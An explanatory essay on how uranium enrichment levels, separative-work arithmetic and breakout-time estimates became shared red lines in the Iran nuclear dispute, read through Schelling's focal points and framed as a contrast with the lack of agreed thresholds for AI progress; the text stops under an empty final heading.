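# Uranium enrichment levels, breakout time and declared red lines as shared markers, and what AI progress lacks by comparison

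## Enriched uranium, red lines and focal points

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope U-235 in a quantity of uranium. It produces fuel for power stations and, carried further, the explosive material for nuclear bombs. Over the past two decades, governments have argued about Iran's enrichment programme in terms of a few levels, above all 20, 60 and 90 percent, and estimates of how many weeks or months Iran would need to reach 90 percent. Some leaders also named a point that Iran must not pass. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026.

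Hostile governments came some way towards accepting that a particular level of uranium enrichment, such as 90 percent, marks the point where a danger begins, and a government might threaten war over it. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has plenty of measurements, from the amount of computation used to train a model to the length of the tasks it can finish. One of these could serve the same purpose only if rival states also accepted it, perhaps without ever saying so to one another, as the point where a danger begins.

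### Bomb material and bombs

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent U-235. Almost all the rest is U-238, a slightly heavier isotope that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Centrifuges separate the two by weight, and the *enrichment level* is the percentage of the resulting uranium that is U-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to roughly 3 to 5 percent. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and enriched uranium below that counts as low-enriched. Weapon-grade uranium is usually defined as 90 percent or more, and *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, an estimate on the Iran Watch website (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025), uses that definition.

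Uranium does not change abruptly at 20 or 90 percent enrichment. For much of the scale, a fuel programme and a bomb programme look alike, which is why Iran could insist throughout that its aims were peaceful while its opponents saw a weapons effort in the same plants. Higher levels are harder to explain as peaceful. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* states flatly, without a source, that uranium at 60 percent has no peaceful purpose. That is too strong as a general rule, since some research reactors and the reactors of American submarines run on highly enriched uranium, but Iran's one working power reactor, at Bushehr, has no use for such fuel.

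The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps track of such material. States that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, under which they declare their nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. The agency cannot force a state to comply, but its 35-nation board can find a state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

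When the strikes of June 2025 began, Iran's stock of uranium at up to 60 percent weighed 440.9 kg by the IAEA's estimate, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The count of ten is based on the agency's *significant quantity*, its reference amount for one possible bomb, which is 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. At 60 percent enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of U-235, just over ten times that amount.

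That counts only material, and a bomb needs much more. Uranium leaves an enrichment plant as a gaseous compound. Lincy and Milhollin explain that someone must then turn it into metal, shape the metal into components, and have all the other parts of a working device ready. This stage is called *weaponization*. The IAEA concluded that Iran ran a coordinated weapons programme between 1999 and 2003. Lincy and Milhollin see ample public evidence that Iran tried to master the remaining steps, but no conclusive evidence that it succeeded. They add that much of this work can be done in a laboratory, where outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

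So public debate focused on the material. *Breakout time*, the other number in constant use, also covers only the material. It is the estimated time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, and excludes the time needed to build the bomb. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described this kind of substitution. He argued that when people cannot observe the thing they care about, they have to base their bargain on something they can observe. A buyer of votes cannot see into the polling booth, so he pays if his candidate wins. A firm cannot measure its salesman's effort, so it pays him a commission on sales. Where performance is a matter of degree, the parties may have to pick an arbitrary limit and treat everything beyond it as a breach.

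### Focal points

An arbitrary limit is useful only if both sides have the same one in mind. Schelling's best-known idea, the focal point, explains how they might arrive at the same limit even when they cannot talk or do not trust what the other side tells them.

Schelling asked a few dozen people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City on a given day if they had agreed on no place or time, could not communicate, and knew the other person had the same instructions. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Grand Central has no special merit as a place to meet a stranger. People chose it because they thought the other person would think of it, and would expect them to think of it too. A *focal point* is an option like this, which parties settle on because each expects the others to notice it.

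The evidence is thin by modern standards. Schelling called his sample unscientific and noted that the Grand Central result may reflect where his respondents lived, in New Haven, Connecticut. This does little to weaken the idea, because he thought prominence depends on the time, the place and who the people are, so a different group would choose a different meeting place.

Some of his other puzzles bear more directly on percentages:

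- He asked people to name a sum of money, on the understanding that all of them would receive it if all named the same one. Twelve of 41 wrote $1,000,000, and only three wrote anything other than a power of ten. Round numbers attract people who are trying to coordinate.
- On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who headed for the house all met. The four who chose a crossroads chose four different ones. A focal point has to be unique as well as prominent.
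- He asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to split a tax of $25 without conferring, and most of them split it in proportion to income. When he added family size, spending habits and other details, most went back to an equal split. Extra information had drowned the signal.

In the tax puzzle, each player would rather the other paid more, yet most of them still settled on the same split. In a military version, Schelling had people play two commanders who each wanted as much territory as possible but also wanted to avoid a clash, and who had to draw their lines without communicating. More than 60 percent of the players on each side drew the line along the river. The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines, and nearly every pairing of those lines would have ended in fighting. The river might favour one commander, but the other still accepted it because he could not expect his opponent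 to stop anywhere else.

Schelling argues that open negotiation works in a similar way. A party that gives ground needs a stopping point that the other side will believe. A negotiator who has been demanding 60 percent can fall back to 50 and hold there, but if he falls back to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep sliding. He can defend the halfway point, though perhaps weakly, by asking "If not here, where?"

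### Limits in war, and limits on a sliding scale

Schelling took the argument further in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which deals with how states threaten each other and how they keep wars limited. A blog post, Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), reprints much of the relevant chapter. Schelling started from the fact that armies held back poison gas on the battlefields of the Second World War and nuclear weapons in Korea. Each side can guess that the other will understand a rule of "no gas", but "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom, and enemies who cannot negotiate have no way to settle on the same answers. The same applied to nuclear weapons, since a commander who has used ten has no obvious reason not to use an eleventh.

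Other limits in the Korean War were geographic. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu River, which was also a national border. Schelling acknowledged that some boundaries have much less basis. Parallels of latitude, he wrote, are merely lines on a map, "but they are on everybody's map", and the 38th parallel became a place to stop. He also conceded that a small nuclear explosive differs little in its effects from an equal weight of ordinary explosive dropped in one attack. People distinguish between the two by convention, but that convention still restrains them.

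Limits erode easily on a scale without conspicuous boundaries. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling describes a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling calls this "salami tactics", in which each step is too small to justify punishment.

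Enrichment is this sort of scale. On Schelling's reasoning, the clearest limit would be no enrichment at all, the counterpart of "no gas", since any permitted level leaves room to ask why not slightly more. Once a state is enriching, a limit at 90 percent resembles the 38th parallel more than the Yalu. It has a physical basis, because bomb-makers prefer uranium enriched to about that level, but 89 percent is very nearly as good, and the limit holds only to the extent that everybody recognizes it.

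Schelling did not think a single line was always the best policy. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he argued that where an act consists of many small steps, a threat to punish each step a little may be more believable than a threat to do something terrible at one critical point. For example, a man who means to kick a dog could be punished modestly for every step he takes towards it. In *Arms and Influence* he added that, as a second-best, a country that cannot make its limits exact and fully reliable may also discourage small encroachments by being known to overreact occasionally. Graduated punishment requires a penalty that can be applied in small amounts, as sanctions can but an air campaign mostly cannot. Unpredictability discourages the opponent, but it also leaves him unsure what would keep him safe.

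### What a red line adds

That second condition matters because a threat contains a promise. Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot", can deter only if the listener also believes that stopping will save him. Both the threat and the promise depend on a shared idea of what counts as a step. If one government believes that installing equipment crosses the line and the other believes that only finished weapon-grade uranium does, the second may cross the first's limit without knowing it. The first must then either attack a government that thought it was complying or let the threat lapse. A usable limit therefore has to specify in advance whether a trace of uranium above 90 percent counts or only enough for a bomb, and who does the measuring.

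A *red line* is a stated limit, together with a threat to punish anyone who crosses it, usually with force or sanctions. A focal point needs neither a threat nor a declaration. Nobody declared Grand Central Station to be the meeting place, for example. A government can declare a red line wherever it likes, but the threat is easier to believe when the line lies on a focal point. Although inspectors could precisely measure a breach of a 37 percent limit, nobody could say why the limit was 37, so an opponent who reached 38 might reasonably doubt that bombs would follow.

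A declaration can also create the focal point. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to choose the same letter, with different prizes for different letters. One player proposed R, and the organiser then cut off communication. Thirteen of 17 players chose R, most of them without knowing whether it suited their partner, because it was the only letter proposed. Schelling concluded that one side can negotiate alone as long as the other side hears it, and that even a refusal may only confirm that the message arrived. The effect depends on there being only one proposal, which is not the case when allies declare different lines.

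Red lines also differ in whether they are meant to prevent an action or to force one. Schelling called the first kind of threat *deterrence* and the second *compellence*. A warning to Iran not to pass a given enrichment level is deterrence, while a demand that Iran surrender uranium it already holds is compellence. By Schelling's reasoning, the demand is harder to state clearly and harder to satisfy, because it raises the questions of how much Iran must surrender, by when, and whether a second demand will follow.

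### The Iranian case in dates

Sources disagree about when and why the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. A Reuters report in The Straits Times dates the finding to 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing, and attributes it to Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates it to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The earlier date is more likely right, because the board's resolution of September 2026, as Reuters described it, cites both the June 2025 finding and a separate June 2026 demand that Iran declare its remaining enriched uranium. The order matters politically because, on the Arms Control Association's dating, the breach would be a consequence of the bombing.

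The September 2026 referral was the first in twenty years. After the previous one, in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto action by the Council.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu draws a red line on Iranian enrichment in a speech at the UN |
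| November 2013 | Iran and six powers reach an interim deal; Iran agrees to stop enriching above 5 percent while talks continue |
| July 2015 | A full agreement caps Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent |
| May 2018 | The United States withdraws from the agreement |
| April 2021 | Iran begins enriching uranium to up to 60 percent |
| June 2025 | Israel, then the United States, strike Iranian nuclear sites |
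| 28 February 2026 | Israel and the United States launch a new war on Iran, which again includes strikes on nuclear sites |
| 9 September 2026 | The IAEA's board votes 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council |

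## Why 20, 60 and 90 percent stand out

Enrichment levels range continuously from the 0.7 percent of natural uranium to almost 100 percent, but most of the argument about Iran came to focus on 20, 60 and 90 percent. The reasons are partly physical, because enrichment takes a measurable amount of work and most of it comes at the low end of the scale. The other reasons are historical, and some go back to American reactor exports in the 1950s.

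### Separative work

Enrichment sorts uranium without adding anything to it. A plant splits the uranium it takes in, the *feed*, into the *product*, which contains a larger share of U-235 than the feed, and the *tails*, which contain a smaller share. Some U-235 always stays in the tails because extracting the last of it would cost more than it is worth.

Two equations keep the accounts. If F, P and T are the kilograms of feed, product and tails, and x is the share of U-235 in each, then

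F = P + T

F·x(feed) = P·x(product) + T·x(tails)

The first equation counts all the uranium and the second counts only the U-235.

The separative work unit (SWU) is the standard measure of the effort. To calculate it, engineers assign every kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends only on its enrichment:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The separative work is the value that comes out of the plant minus the value that went in:

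SWU = P·V(product) + T·V(tails) − F·V(feed)

The value V measures how well separated the two uranium isotopes are, not the uranium's price. It is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either isotope. Nearly pure U-238 therefore has a high value, although nobody could make a bomb from it.

In *SWU for You and Me* (2009), the physicist Jeremy Bernstein derives this function by starting with the work needed for one tiny change in concentration and then integrating, or adding up all the tiny changes. He notes that separation is easier when the mixture contains more unlike pairs of atoms. The number of unlike pairs is proportional to x(1 − x), which is largest at 50 percent and very small in natural uranium, where almost every atom is U-238. The curvature of V is 1/[x(1 − x)]², so a small shift takes the most work where unlike pairs are scarcest, which is why the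 first few percentage points take so much. Bernstein also points out that a SWU has the dimension of mass, like a kilogram, and becomes a rate only when a plant's capacity is quoted per year.

Take 1 kg of uranium at 90 percent, made from natural uranium (more exactly 0.711 percent U-235) with tails at 0.3 percent. The balance equations give the feed as (0.9 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), about 218.2 kg, which leaves 217.2 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so

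SWU = 1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193

The amount of work required depends on the tails level. Simon Henderson, writing for the Washington Institute, a US think tank, used a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin and got 170 SWU for the same kilogram with tails at 0.4 percent. By the balance equations, this option takes less work but requires about 70 kg more natural uranium. Estimates that look inconsistent often differ only in the tails level they assume.

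### How much of the work lies behind each level

The same formula shows how far along a state is if it stops partway. The table is based on the uranium needed to produce 1 kg enriched to 90 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent throughout.

| Enrichment level | Uranium needed at that level | Work already done | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 | 193 SWU |
| 3.67% (cap in the 2015 agreement) | 27 kg | 64% | 69 SWU |
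| 5% | 19 kg | 71% | 56 SWU |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% | 18 SWU |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% | 4.5 SWU |
| 90% | 1 kg | 100% | 0 |

A state with ordinary reactor fuel at 5 percent has done about seven tenths of the work of enriching it to 90 percent, though 5 percent sounds like barely a start. Analysts estimate breakout time by dividing the remaining work by a plant's annual enrichment capacity.

*Bibi's Bomb* (2012), a post on the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis's blog, Arms Control Wonk, illustrates the result with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them U-235. Removing 860 of the other atoms leaves seven in 140, or 5 percent. Removing another 105 leaves seven in 35, or 20 percent. Removing a final 27 leaves seven in eight, which is close to 90 percent. (A correction in the post changes 27 to 34, but 27 fits these proportions.) By the same count, uranium at 60 percent is seven atoms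 in about twelve, so only about four more have to be removed to reach seven in eight.

This simplified picture treats every removal as equally hard and ignores the U-235 lost in the tails. It therefore puts 87 percent of the work before the 5 percent mark, while the formula puts 71 percent there. Both show that most of the work comes early. Netanyahu's cartoon bomb at the UN in 2012 had labels at 70 and 90 percent, which were shares of the work, not enrichment levels.

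The curve of cumulative work bends gradually, without the sharp "knee bend" that the post describes at around 20 percent. The formula gives 83 percent of the work at 10 percent enrichment, 88 at 15, 90 at 20 and 94 at 30. The curve alone provides no particular reason to draw a line at 20 percent rather than 15 or 25.

For Iran's actual stock, the Princeton physicist Rob Goldston calculated a higher share than the table's 98 percent. In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, he wrote that Iran had put about 55,330 SWU into its 440.9 kg of 60 percent uranium and needed only 564 more to bring it to 90 percent, so 99 percent of the work was already done. His first figure agrees with the formula at 0.3 percent tails, but at that level the last step would take about 1,330 SWU, not 564. Goldston does not state which tails level he used for the last step, but 20 percent reproduces his 564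 almost exactly. At 20 percent, some of the U-235 would stay in the leftover uranium, which also accounts for his count of nine bombs where the IAEA estimated ten. Lincy and Milhollin, who put the share at "over 90 percent", assumed 1 percent tails in the last step, and their own worksheet implies nearly 98 percent.

The difference between 98 and 99 percent matters because the remaining work determines the time needed, and one estimate of that work is more than twice the other. Both estimates are small compared with the work Iran had already done, so Goldston's main point holds under either assumption.

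He also calculated that Iran's stocks at all the lower levels together had taken another 54,540 SWU to produce, almost as much as the 60 percent uranium. The enrichment level alone doesn't show this work, and a state can do a great deal of it without reaching a well-known level if it accumulates enough material below that level.

### Where the 20 percent line came from

*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, by Brown and Glaser, uses archival records to trace the border between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium to 1954. President Eisenhower had launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology, and the United States was about to export research reactors. A National Security Council directive required that their fuel be "of less than weapons grade". Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy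 Commission, had to translate that phrase into a number, and he found that there had been "no official determination" of which enrichments counted as weapon quality.

Hafstad relied on information from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. He judged uranium enriched up to 10 percent safe in any quantity. He would permit exports of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent only if each country's total holdings stayed below a cap. He thought a weapon made from 20 percent uranium would "require the utmost ingenuity", but he did not call it impossible.

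The reason for going to 20 percent rather than the safe level of 10 was reactor performance. Higher enrichment allows a more compact core and a stronger supply of neutrons, which researchers want. American research reactors ran on 93 percent fuel. Hafstad expected that a foreign customer using 20 percent fuel would need only about a fifth to a quarter more U-235, without much loss of usefulness. Brown and Glaser conclude that he chose 20 percent to limit the damage to reactor cost and performance, and relied on the cap to contain the extra risk. Washington also had a commercial motive, since it hoped that customers for research reactors would later buy American power stations.

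Neither the cap on fuel per country nor the 20 percent limit lasted. A single reactor of a popular export type could hold nearly as much fuel as the cap allowed for a whole country. In 1958 the United States dropped the 20 percent limit as well and began exporting weapon-grade fuel, and by 1978 it had shipped almost 18 tons of highly enriched uranium. The Soviet Union did much the same for its allies. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability of High-Assay* (2025), from a group of independent experts on fissile materials, puts the number of non-nuclear states that received such reactors from the two powers at about forty.

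After India's first nuclear test, in 1974, the United States revived the 20 percent limit for new exports. In 1978 it started a programme to develop low-enriched fuels for reactors that had been running on weapon-grade uranium. An international study in 1980 called enrichment of 20 percent or less "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier". Hafstad had considered the 20 percent limit adequate only with a cap on quantity, and nobody revived the cap.

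The 20 percent threshold then spread. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted it in 1979 as the lower limit of weapon-usable uranium in its rule on physical protection. Congress also wrote it into law, and the US Code (2017) defines highly enriched uranium as uranium at "20 percent or more". The IAEA classes uranium at 20 percent and above as "direct use" material, with a significant quantity of 25 kg of U-235, and uranium below that as "indirect use", with a significant quantity of 75 kg. These definitions create a jump at 20 percent that doesn't exist in the physics. Fifty kilograms of U-235 counts as two thirds of a significant quantity in uranium enriched to 19.9 percent, but as two significant quantities at 20 percent.

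### The argument over fuel just below the line

Engineers design right up to the 20 percent line. Many designers of small modular reactors, which are meant to be cheaper and quicker to build than conventional ones, want fuel enriched to 19.75 percent. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent is called high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Since 2020, Congress has put several billion dollars into producing it and into reactors that would use it.

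Kemp, Lyman and three colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the 20 percent line is too high. One of the colleagues was Garwin, who designed the device for the first hydrogen bomb test. They estimated that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could be used in a practical weapon, and warned that a single reactor of some proposed types might hold enough of it. They proposed keeping power reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent, or guarding richer fuel as strictly as highly enriched uranium.

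Kemp and colleagues argue that regulators created a loophole largely without intending to. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20 percent from its security rules, despite what Los Alamos had found in 1954. The reasons remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest it was probably because HALEU was rare, research reactors used little of it, and the industry panel that shaped the rules expected a future powered by plutonium, which would have made HALEU seem a minor worry. They also cite 1984 testimony to Congress by J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, that such uranium was usable in weapons at enrichments as low as 10 percent.

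The technical estimate is open to question because it comes from a simple formula and unclassified data. The authors acknowledge this by asking the weapons laboratories, which have the classified test results, for a new study.

The nuclear industry and some academics objected. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, disputed the article in an open letter to *Science*. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing in several respects. On policy, they argued that a limit should come from weighing risks against benefits, and that Kemp and colleagues had almost entirely ignored the harm a lower limit would do to nuclear technology.

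This principle is hard to fault, and Hafstad followed it in 1954. Kemp and colleagues also present their figure of 10 to 12 percent as a reasonable balance of risks and benefits, with modest economic consequences. So nobody in this exchange claims that physics alone determines the number. They disagree about how hard it would be to make a weapon from such fuel, and about how much reactor designers would lose without it. Classified studies could narrow the first disagreement, while the second depends on reactors that mostly do not exist yet.

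The official response did not change the line. Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, replied in a January 2025 letter (NNSA, 2025). IPFM reports that she was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, and that she listed reactor type and the fuel's quantity, form and enrichment among the factors that matter. Kemp's co-author Edwin Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, has continued to press for the strictest security category for larger amounts.

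### Sixty percent

Sixty percent became a marker because Iran enriched uranium to that level and stayed there. No rulebook mentions 60 percent, and the IAEA puts uranium enriched to 21 percent in the same category as uranium enriched to 89 percent.

By 22 February 2021, Iran had been enriching uranium to 20 percent for several weeks. In a speech that day, Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said that Iran would not stop there and might go to 60 percent for nuclear propulsion and other purposes, according to Iran Watch's *Iran to Increase Uranium Enrichment to 60% If Needed* (2021). A Reuters report, published by Asharq Al-Awsat as *Khamenei Says Iran May Enrich Uranium to 60% Purity if Needed*, put the new figure in context by giving the 3.67 percent cap in the 2015 agreement, the 20 percent Iran had reached before the agreement, and the 90 percent suitable for a weapon. By 2021 these older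 figures were familiar enough that a new one could be explained by comparison with them.

Iran told the IAEA in April that it would start enriching to 60 percent. France, Germany and Britain replied in a joint statement, published by the UK government as *Iran to start uranium enrichment up to 60%*, that Iran had "no credible civilian need for enrichment at this level". Iran gave propulsion as its use, which is a real use for such uranium, but it had no nuclear-powered vessels. The other civilian uses have been shrinking for decades. A conversion programme that began in 1978 has been moving research reactors to fuel below 20 percent. Producers of molybdenum-99, a medical isotope, used to make it by irradiating highly enriched uranium. In March 2023 the American nuclear security agency, NNSA (2023), announced that a Belgian plant had switched to low-enriched material, which completed the change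 at all the major producers.

Enrichment to 60 percent is evidence about Iran's intentions in a way that enrichment to 5 percent is not, though Iran might also have wanted the 60 percent stock as a bargaining chip. Goldston treats that stock as worth bargaining for.

The 60 percent level also matters because it may be high enough for a weapon. In *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) argued that Iran could already make a nuclear explosive from its 60 percent uranium without enriching it further. Iran then held 43.1 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity. Lincy and Milhollin agree that direct use is possible but think Iran is unlikely to choose it, since the weapon would be larger and heavier and the last step to 90 percent takes so little time. If Albright and Burkhard are right, a red line at 90 percent comes too late, because a state could have its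 bomb material without crossing it.

### Ninety percent

The 90 percent mark reflects weapon-makers' usual practice more than a strict threshold. Goldston writes of "so-called" weapon-grade uranium, and some writers on Iran put the mark at 93 percent. South Africa enriched uranium to between 80 and 93 percent for the nuclear weapons it built and later gave up.

Weapons need more uranium at lower enrichment, which makes them larger, heavier and harder to deliver. The effect is gradual, so a bomb made with 85 percent enriched uranium would be slightly worse than one made with 90 percent. Stopping at 85 would save little work, since going from 60 to 90 percent takes about 2 percent of the total enrichment work.

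Analysts therefore need 90 percent mostly as an end point for calculating breakout time, because they can't estimate how long Iran would take to produce weapon-grade uranium without first defining weapon-grade. Albright and Burkhard could announce a breakout time of zero in 2022, when others still estimated weeks, because they accepted 60 percent as good enough.

### What is physical and what is convention

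The numbers are conventions. Hafstad might have chosen 15 percent, and Washington dropped the 20 percent line for well over a decade before reviving it. But both sides have to accept the physical facts behind the numbers.

Enrichment is measured on a single ordered scale, so an Iranian official and an Israeli one will agree that 60 percent is further along than 20, whatever they think about the purpose. Each step also reduces the work left to reach weapon-grade uranium, regardless of why a state took it. A government that enriches to 20 percent to fuel a research reactor has already done nine tenths of that work. People can dispute whether the danger begins at 12, 60 or 90 percent, but nobody doubts that it exists, because states have built and tested weapons with uranium from the upper part of the scale. Diluting enriched uranium moves it back down the scale and throws away the work that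 went into it. In March 2026, Iran's foreign minister could therefore present an offer to dilute the 60 percent stock as a large concession.

These facts limit which enrichment levels can usefully serve as a convention. A state that has enriched uranium to 20 percent has little work left to reach 90, so opponents had good reason to treat Iran's move to that level as a crisis. If each percentage point took the same effort, 20 percent would be only about a fifth of the way to 90, and a threat of war over it would look premature. As far as his memorandum shows, Hafstad did not derive his number from the enrichment curve. He was thinking about reactors and about what a foreign government could do with the fuel as delivered.

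Ten percent had a better technical claim than 20 percent in 1954, because Hafstad considered uranium at that level safe in any quantity. The NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*, an American table taken from IAEA guidance, still tightens the security requirements at 10 percent and again at 20. Kemp and colleagues would like to move the main limit to about 10 percent. Yet that level has played hardly any part in the dispute with Iran. Hafstad's original scheme needed two levels and a formula for quantities in between, and governments kept only the part that can be stated in one sentence. This is what we would expect from Schelling's tax puzzle, in which most people went back to an equal split once they had too many details to consider.

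## How breakout time is calculated

An enrichment level shows how far a quantity of uranium has come, but it does not show how soon the uranium could reach 90 percent. That also depends on how much uranium the state holds and how fast its plants can work. Breakout time puts all of this into a single figure. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Choose the amount of weapon-grade uranium that counts as enough for one bomb.
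2. Work out the SWU needed to produce it, and subtract the work already done on the uranium in stock.
3. Divide the remainder by the plants' capacity in SWU per year.
4. Add the time needed to get the machines ready.

### Starting from natural uranium

Suppose Iran has only natural uranium and wants 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, treat as enough for one weapon. At 193 SWU per kilogram, with tails at 0.3 percent, that takes about 4,825 SWU. In 2015 Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges, a model called the IR-1. If each does 0.9 SWU a year, then

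9,000 × 0.9 = 8,100 SWU a year, and 4,825 / 8,100 = 0.6 years, or about 7 months.

With 5,060 machines, the number that the 2015 nuclear agreement allowed Iran to operate,

5,060 × 0.9 = 4,554 SWU a year, and 4,825 / 4,554 = 1.06 years, or nearly 13 months.

The Wisconsin Project, the research group behind Iran Watch, published almost the same estimates in 2015: 6.8 months for 9,000 machines and one year for 5,060. It assumed that Iran could make a bomb with less uranium, which reduced the work to about 4,000 SWU, but also that each machine did only 0.79 SWU a year. The smaller amount of work shortens the breakout time by about as much as the slower machines lengthen it.

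The effects of other reasonable assumptions do not cancel out. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the IAEA, wrote in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that Iran's IR-1s had averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. The IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg of U-235, is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which takes about 5,360 SWU to produce. At Heinonen's rates, 5,060 machines would need nine and a half to 17 months to do between 4,000 and 5,360 SWU of work. One year falls within that range, but so do several other round figures.

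### Starting from enriched uranium

So far the calculation has ignored the enriched uranium that Iran already had. The Wisconsin Project estimates that Iran held 8,306 kg of uranium gas enriched to about 3.5 percent in November 2015, and that 1,053 kg of it would have been enough for one bomb. Enriching that gas the rest of the way takes 955 SWU instead of 4,000. This cuts breakout time from 6.8 months to 1.6 with 9,000 centrifuges, and from a year to 2.9 months with 5,060.

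Part of this saving comes from wasting uranium. The Wisconsin Project assumed tails of 1 percent in the final stage, which discards much of the U-235 in the feed. A state with eight tonnes in store and a deadline to meet has no reason to conserve uranium. With tails at 0.3 percent, the same formula gives about 1,430 SWU, or 50 percent more work.

Heinonen assumed the same number of machines, 9,000, and a similar stock, but estimated three months, nearly double the Wisconsin Project's figure. He used a larger target, about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium, but also a faster machine, so these two inputs cannot explain the gap. The cause is hard to identify because he did not publish his calculations for the stock.

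### How a year became a set of limits

A government can also run the calculation backwards, starting with the breakout time it wants and working out what combination of machines and uranium would give that time. The Obama administration wanted at least a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a State Department official describing breakout as "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the talks.

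The White House's April 2015 outline, reprinted by the journalist Jamie Dupree, cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all of them IR-1s. For ten years, only 5,060 of these could enrich uranium, and for at least 15 years Iran could not enrich above 3.67 percent. The final agreement in July, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, also capped Iran's enriched uranium stock at 300 kg of gas. According to the Office of Senator Joe Manchin, Iran had to get rid of 98 percent of its enriched uranium to meet that cap.

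The three limits depend on one another. The 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, enough to make 7.6 kg of the 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium needed, and Iran would already have done about 945 SWU on it. That leaves 3,880 SWU, which 5,060 centrifuges at 0.9 SWU a year each would finish in about ten months. The table repeats the calculation with one limit relaxed at a time, treating every centrifuge as an IR-1 and leaving out set-up time.

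| Terms | Approximate breakout time |
|---|---|
| The agreement: 5,060 machines, 300 kg at 3.67 percent | 10 months |
| 19,000 machines, 300 kg at 3.67 percent | under 3 months |
| 5,060 machines, 10,000 kg at 3.67 percent | 4.5 months |
| 5,060 machines, 300 kg at 20 percent | 5 weeks |

The enrichment cap lengthened breakout time as much as the cut in centrifuges did, even though the cut got more attention. A number as odd as 3.67 percent could matter without being memorable because it was an input to breakout time, which people remembered.

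The simple division gives ten months instead of twelve because it assumes that the machines work together perfectly, which real ones do not. Albright and Burkhard, of the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, built a calculator that corrects for this using simulations of Iran's plants and data on how its machines had performed. It also allows for Iran reinstalling the IR-1s it had put into storage. For January 2016, when the agreement took effect, the calculator gives 12.4 months, close to the official twelve.

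But the agreement also put about 1,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type, the IR-2m, into storage. If Iran reinstalled those as well, Albright and Burkhard's estimate falls to seven or eight months. They credit each IR-2m with 3.6 SWU a year, so 1,000 of them would add almost 80 percent to the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s. American officials assumed that Iran would leave these machines in storage while racing for a bomb. It is hard to see why Iran would do that, although reinstalling them would take months and inspectors would be watching them. Albright and Burkhard say that senior officials acknowledged the assumption to one of them in private, and that nobody in favour of the agreement wanted to discuss it in public. That account comes from two critics, but the capacity calculation does not depend on it.

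According to the Congressional Research Service, the twelve-month breakout time under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal would have begun to shorten in January 2026, when the limits on enrichment capacity started to lapse. Supporters of the deal presented twelve months as a success, while critics complained that it was too short and would last only for the first decade.

Restoring all of the agreement's limits would not have restored a one-year breakout time, because Iran learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges after the United States left in 2018. Iran could ship out its uranium and put its centrifuges in storage, but it would keep that experience. State Department officials later said that a return to the agreement would give a breakout time of less than a year. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* also gives Iran's experience as the reason for doubting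 that a one-year breakout time was still feasible.

### From a year to zero

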